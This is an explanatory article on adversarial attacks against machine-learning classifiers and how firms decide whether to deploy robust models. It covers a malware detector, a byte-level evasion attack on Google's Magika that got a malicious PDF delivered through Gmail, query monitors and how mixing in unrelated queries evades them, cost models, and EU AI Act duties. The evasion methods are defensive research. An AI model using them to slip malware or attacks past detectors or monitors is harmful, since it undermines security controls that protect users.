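Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, measured how the layers of a malware detector interact. The first layer looks for signatures, which are byte patterns from known malware. A "static" model then examines the file without running it, and a "dynamic" model classifies the file by its behavior in an emulator, which takes about eight seconds per file. In the standard version, every file that the first two layers don't flag goes to the emulator, and the average decision takes at least four seconds. In faster versions, the static model also clears files that it scores as very unlikely to be malware, so they skip the emulator. One of these versions still caught about 96% of malware with about 1% false alarms.

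The researchers then altered 700 malware samples without changing what the malware does. In the standard version, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know the signatures and about 25% when the attacker did. In the version with the most aggressive filtering, an attacker could beat the whole system by fooling the static model alone, because files that model cleared never reached the emulator. That version's dynamic model was also trained on only 3,373 emulation reports, compared with 67,611 in the standard version, and it stopped almost none of the attacks that got past the first two layers.

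These results probably overstate the detector's robustness. The researchers optimised the attacks against the early layers or a surrogate, never against the complete system, and none of the attacks targeted the dynamic model. Attacks that got past the first two layers also did some damage even when they ultimately failed, because they triggered the slow emulation. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether attackers could overload the system this way.

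An owner also has to decide what the system returns when it can't process an input, such as when an emulator crashes or the static model fails on a malformed file. Defaulting to "harmless" lets an attacker evade detection by causing a crash, while defaulting to "malicious" gives honest users more false alarms. Ponte and colleagues left such files out of their tests. This makes their versions easier to compare, but it means they didn't measure this kind of evasion.

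### How a file-type model became a security control

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, studied Magika, a Google model that identifies file types. Gmail relied on Magika for part of its security, although the model was not built for that purpose. Running every malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail looks for known malware first, then identifies the type of each remaining file and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type. Magika was one of the tools Gmail used to identify the type.

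Magika identified files more accurately, as its developers intended, and Google reported that this let it send 11% more files to specialised document scanners. The developers said they hadn't designed the model to resist attack. But Gmail used Magika's label to choose which scanner examined a file, and that made the model a security control. If Magika mislabelled a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the file could go to a scanner that didn't check for malicious PDFs. The attacker could then skip the hardest part of the job, which was to fool the right scanner.

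Google had also published the Magika weights that Gmail was using, so anyone could run a white-box attack on their own copy without querying Gmail. The model reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, whatever the file's size. Nasr and colleagues attacked files in seven common formats, changing only bytes that the files could work without. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of the samples, and changing more made it misidentify all of them.

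The 90% is the rate of misrouting, not the share of malware that would reach an inbox. With Gmail's permission, the researchers tested the whole system by sending an altered malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it. They had chosen a sample that popular antivirus programs didn't recognise and got around other checks, including rules based on file names. These steps could make the file harder for some recipients to open. The test shows that the whole system could fail, but it doesn't measure how often it would.

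The team then looked for a defence that would hold up when attackers had the public model but not the production one.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain the model and keep the new weights secret | Success with 10 changed bytes fell from 90% to 35%, but rose again when attackers trained more surrogates |
| Secretly change which parts of the file the model reads | Attackers with enough surrogates still succeeded more than 90% of the time |
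| Adversarial training | Clean accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when training against 10-byte changes, and below 90% for 15; larger changes still succeeded almost every time |
| Scramble the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them | Attackers with 512 surrogates needed 50 bytes for a 20% success rate |

Google deployed the last of these. It scrambles file bytes with a single round of AES, a standard encryption method, and the model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. More rounds made the model much less accurate. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

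The figures before and after the fix are not directly comparable, because the attacker who needed to change 13 bytes had the production weights and the one who needed to change 50 did not. Part of the improvement therefore comes from secrecy alone, and an attacker who stole the key and the weights could still succeed. Nasr and colleagues concede that the number of changed bytes is an imperfect measure of effort, because a malware author can change more. They aimed only to stop the file-type model from being the easiest part of the system to attack.

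### Defences that threat models leave out

Most research on adversarial examples tests a model on its own. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) that this gives attackers too much freedom and defenders too few options. In the usual threat model, an attacker can send any number of queries without anyone noticing or responding. A defender can only change the model or filter its inputs, and all 31 evasion defences in one popular open-source toolkit work this way. Real systems can also limit queries, block accounts, raise alarms and call in a person.

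The main example is a 2023 attack on software that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker is a staff member who has the detector's weights. In the version with partial knowledge, this person also knows of about 30% of the week's roughly 82,500 record requests, or nearly 25,000. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140 a week. Someone with as much access as the attacker would probably work in the IT department and could bypass the detector.

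Eykholt and colleagues also tested whether a system could detect an attack in progress. Attack methods such as PGD and Square Attack try many slightly different versions of one image, so the researchers added a monitor that compares each query with the previous 50. All 100 attacks of each kind eventually fooled an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network when it had no monitor, but only 7 PGD attacks and 13 Square attacks succeeded before the monitor detected them. The monitor raised no false alarms on more than 130,000 ordinary test items.

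The attacks in this simulation may have exceeded their stated budget, because the same network kept 51.6% accuracy in a standard PGD test. The false-alarm test was also easier than real use, where people may send the same photograph twice or several frames of one video. Attackers could evade the monitor fairly easily by mixing unrelated images into their queries. This raised the number of successful attacks to about 25 of each kind, and nearly all attacks succeeded once there were enough unrelated images to exceed the monitor's memory.

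Eykholt and colleagues reply that to evade monitoring, an attacker has to guess how long the monitor's memory is, make extra queries and risk an alarm. They add that even attacks designed to trigger few alarms trigger a few hundred. This is a good reason to include monitoring in a threat model as an obstacle to the attacker, but a weak reason to count on it to stop an attack. Monitoring wouldn't have helped Gmail, for example, because the attackers could do all their searching on a public copy of the model.

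A defence outside the model needs the same adaptive testing as one inside it. The owner should attack the model alone to measure the worst case, where every other defence fails, and then attack the complete system with its limits and alarms switched on. The difference between the two attack success rates shows how much protection the rest of the system provides.

### When a robust model pays for itself

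If the rest of the system doesn't give enough protection, the owner can replace the classifier with a more robust one. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), set out a simple model of that choice. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's clean accuracy, $z$ the accuracy lost by switching to a robust model, and $p$ the share of all inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and an error on an attacked input costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that none fools the robust one, which still makes its usual mistakes. The two models cost the same when

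$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

Collecting the terms shows that the robust model is cheaper when

$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) \;>\; c_n(1-p)\,z$$

The left side is the saving on attacked inputs that only the robust model gets right. The right side is the cost of its extra mistakes on everything else. If both kinds of error cost the same, a term $pz$ cancels and the condition becomes

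$$pA > z$$

With equal costs, a robust model is worth deploying only if the accuracy it loses is less than the attacked share of inputs times the ordinary model's accuracy. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must lose less than 0.95 percentage points, so it must be more than 94.05% accurate.

A robust model also costs more to train. If that adds $D$ per prediction and every error costs $c$, the robust model saves money overall when $c(pA - z) > D$. (The paper's third equation, which adds this cost, has a minus sign where the first requires a plus, but the paper's stated break-even point is correct.) If $pA - z$ is 0.001 and an error costs $1, the robust model saves a tenth of a cent per prediction before the extra training cost, so it would take 100 million predictions to recover an extra $100,000 of training.

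### The case that most firms don't need one

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models for now. They expect attacks to be rare in most businesses, and think that many attackers have easier options. They also cite an experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers. Firms can often reduce the risk more cheaply by other means:

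- making people register or pay before they can use the model
- adding hand-written rules that are hard to get around
- retraining often, so that an attack soon stops working
- checking a random sample of predictions, which puts a limit on the share that can be attacks.

Raff and colleagues discuss a fraud in China in which criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face-recognition check and issue false tax invoices worth $77 million. A more robust face model might have helped, but Raff and colleagues would have preferred that people register in person and sign with a cryptographic key.

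They make exceptions for governments, for banks and other targets where a successful attack pays well, and for companies whose models go into other companies' products. They also expect that attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option as firms fix their other weaknesses.

They assume that robust models stop every attack. This favours robust models, so relaxing the assumption strengthens their conclusion. Other parts of their argument are weaker. They say that robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, but Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that the usual method takes nine times as much per round. They also say that a robust model helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate. The condition $pA > z$ implies the opposite, because a less accurate model gives fewer correct answers for an attacker to spoil.

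The Gmail attacker needed only a download, which is a further objection to Raff and colleagues' argument. They rate white-box evasion as impractical for the average firm, with a probability near zero, because the attacker would need so much inside information. Fooling Gmail's file-type model was also easier than hiding malware from the right scanner, so the usual argument that attackers have simpler options did not apply. Still, Google rejected adversarial training because it would have reduced accuracy, and chose a secret key instead. That fits the advice to look first for protection with smaller drawbacks.

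The most important objection, which Raff and colleagues acknowledge, is that the two kinds of error seldom cost the same. A borrower who gets a loan by mistake may well repay it, while a fraudster will have moved the money out of reach. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, even rare attacks can justify a robust model.

### The accuracy lost

Papers on robust models rarely report how accurate an ordinary model would have been, so the loss $z$ is easy to underestimate. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates it for 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The table gives the average loss compared with the best ordinary model on each test and, where a published score exists, with an ordinary model of the same design.

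| Test and perturbation budget | Robust models | Points below the best ordinary model | Points below the same design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, maximum 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, maximum 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, maximum 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 14.0 |

Comparing a robustly trained model with an ordinary model of the same design comes closer to measuring the effect of robust training itself, while comparing it with the best ordinary model is more relevant to an owner who is free to deploy any model. The scores for ordinary models come from published papers and public leaderboards, not from new tests under the same conditions. Same-design scores were available for all 30 ImageNet models but only 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 models.

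Recent robust models lose less clean accuracy than these averages. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ten most robust models averaged 93.65% clean accuracy, about six points below the best ordinary model.

### When robust models also fail

Real robust models don't stop every attack. Let $R$ be the robust model's accuracy under attack, and $r = c_a/c_n$ the cost of an attacked error relative to an ordinary one. If the ordinary model still always fails, the robust model is cheaper when

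$$p > \frac{z}{z + rR}$$

On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy. A leading robust model has 93.6%, and its lowest known robust accuracy on RobustBench is 73.1%. If all errors are equally harmful, the two models break even when attacks make up 0.059 / (0.059 + 0.731), or about 7.5%, of all inputs. If the robust model stopped every attack, as Raff and colleagues assume, they would break even at 5.9%. If an error on an attacked input is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary error, the break-even share falls to about 0.08%.

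The next table repeats the calculation for the most robust model on each of the four tests. The accuracies under attack in the last three rows come from AutoAttack alone, so the true break-even shares may be higher.

| Test | Best ordinary model | Robust model, clean | Robust model, attacked | Break-even, equal costs | Break-even, 100 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm | 99.50% | 93.60% | 73.10% | 7.5% | 0.08% |
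| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 99.50% | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.4% | 0.05% |
| ImageNet | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% | 16% | 0.20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.08% | 75.13% | 44.78% | 32% | 0.47% |

The result depends heavily on which network the owner would otherwise deploy. If it is an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95.34% accuracy, which Bunzel uses as a stand-in for some of the large robust designs, the loss in accuracy is only 1.74 points, and break-even with equal costs is 2.3% instead of 7.5%.

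The assumption that the ordinary model always fails suits a white-box attacker who stays within the budget. For other attackers, the formula should use $R - R_0$ in place of $R$, where $R_0$ is the share of their attacks that the ordinary model withstands. Suppose attackers without the weights succeed 33% of the time against the ordinary model, and the robust model does no worse under attack than on clean images. Then $R - R_0 = 0.936 - 0.67 = 0.266$, and break-even with equal costs rises to 18%. If attackers blur logos or restyle names, as real phishers do, and the robust model copes no better than the ordinary one, the difference is zero and the robust model is never worth deploying.

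### Deciding with an uncertain attacked share

Owners rarely know precisely what share of inputs is attacked. In the earlier online shop example, the estimate after a month of reviewing payments still ranged from 200 to 1,190 attacks per million. Suppose a classifier with the CIFAR-10 accuracies above faced the same range, and that each error cost $1 on an ordinary input and $100 on an attacked one. The table gives the total cost of errors per million inputs.

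| Attacks per million | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | $25,000 | $69,400 |
| 806 (break-even) | $85,600 | $85,600 |
| 1,190 | $124,000 | $95,900 |

The range includes the break-even point, so we can't tell from the data which model would cost less. An owner who wants the lowest average cost needs to know only the average number of attacks, because each model's cost rises linearly with that number. If the two ends of the range are equally likely, the average is 695 attacks and the ordinary model costs less on average.

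The same calculation shows the most that better information could be worth. If the owner learned that the true number was 1,190, switching to the robust model would save about $28,100. There is a 50% chance of that, so a perfect estimate is worth about $14,000 per million inputs. Testing how many attacks the reviewers recognise would probably cost less.

Uncertainty about costs can matter as much as uncertainty about the number of attacks. If an attacked error costs $50, break-even rises to about 1,600 attacks per million, and the ordinary model is better across the whole range. If it costs $500, break-even falls to about 160, and the robust model is better across the whole range. When the cost is this uncertain, a more precise count of attacks may not help in choosing between the models.

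The share of inputs that are attacks also depends on which model the owner chooses. If criminals learn that the ordinary model is easy to fool and attacks rise to 2,000 per million, that model will cost $205,000. An owner who couldn't absorb that loss might reasonably pay for the robust model even though it costs more on average. But the owner should first look for a check elsewhere in the system that stops as many attacks for less than about $59,000 per million inputs, which is what the robust model's extra mistakes cost in this example.

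### The EU's legal duty

The European Union's AI Act will also make protection against adversarial examples a legal duty for some systems. Article 15 applies to those that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions must state how accurate they are and by what metric. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples.

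The Article uses "robustness" mainly for resilience to errors and faults, which providers may achieve with backups or fail-safe plans. It covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity, so a high robust accuracy score is evidence of meeting the cybersecurity requirement, despite the score's name. The Article sets no minimum score, attack or perturbation budget, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with machine-learning research.

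The duty does not apply yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed it from August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products already covered by EU safety law have until 2 August 2028. The National Law Review gives medical devices and machinery as examples of such products, and warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause in regulation.

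Article 15 covers detecting and responding to attacks as well as preventing them, so a provider who documents only the model's robust accuracy would leave part of the duty unaddressed.

### What an assessment should state

An assessment should give whoever decides on deployment enough detail to repeat the reasoning and to see when it no longer applies. It should state:

- the exact version of the model and the system around it, and what happens after a wrong answer, a crash or an abstention
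- who the expected attackers are, what they know, what they can change and how many attempts they get
- clean accuracy, with the accuracy of the best ordinary alternative
- accuracy under the strongest attack tried, the effort that went into the attack and any certified accuracy
- how often attacks got through the complete system
- the estimated range for the attacked share, and what share of attacks the reviewers recognise
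- the cost of each kind of error, the resulting break-even share and which choice it favours at each end of the range.

The assessment should also list the changes that would make it out of date. For example, an assessment of Magika as a file-type tool could have been accurate, but it stopped being sufficient when Gmail began using the model's labels to choose malware scanners. A change in how a system uses a model's output should trigger a new assessment, even if the model stays the same.

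### What to monitor after release

| What to track | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Attacks found in a random sample of decisions, including confident ones | The attacked share has moved |
| Share of planted test attacks that reviewers recognise | The count of real attacks needs a different correction |
| Near-identical queries, compared across all accounts | Someone is searching for an adversarial example |
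| Disagreement between checks, such as a file's name and its predicted type | An attack has fooled one check but not another |
| Processing time, crashes and abstentions | Attackers are pushing inputs into slow or poorly tested parts of the system |
| New attacks on the model, or on a public model it is based on | The measured success rate is too low |

All of these can also change for innocent reasons. A new phone camera or a busy shopping weekend may produce unusual inputs, so operators should investigate an alarm before blocking customers.

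The owner can use the break-even share to decide how many random decisions to review. In the CIFAR-10 example with attacks that cost 100 times as much, break-even was about 0.08%. By the 3/n rule, reviewers would have to find no attacks in about 3,700 random decisions to be 95% confident that the true share is lower. If they recognise only half of all attacks, they would have to check about 7,400. Finding one attack among 3,700 decisions would raise the upper limit to about 0.13%, above break-even.

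The owner should decide before release what to do if the limit crosses that line. The response might be to review more decisions, require a second check for high-stakes actions, or switch to a robust model that is already trained and tested. Starting to train and test a replacement only then could take weeks, and the attacks would continue in the meantime.
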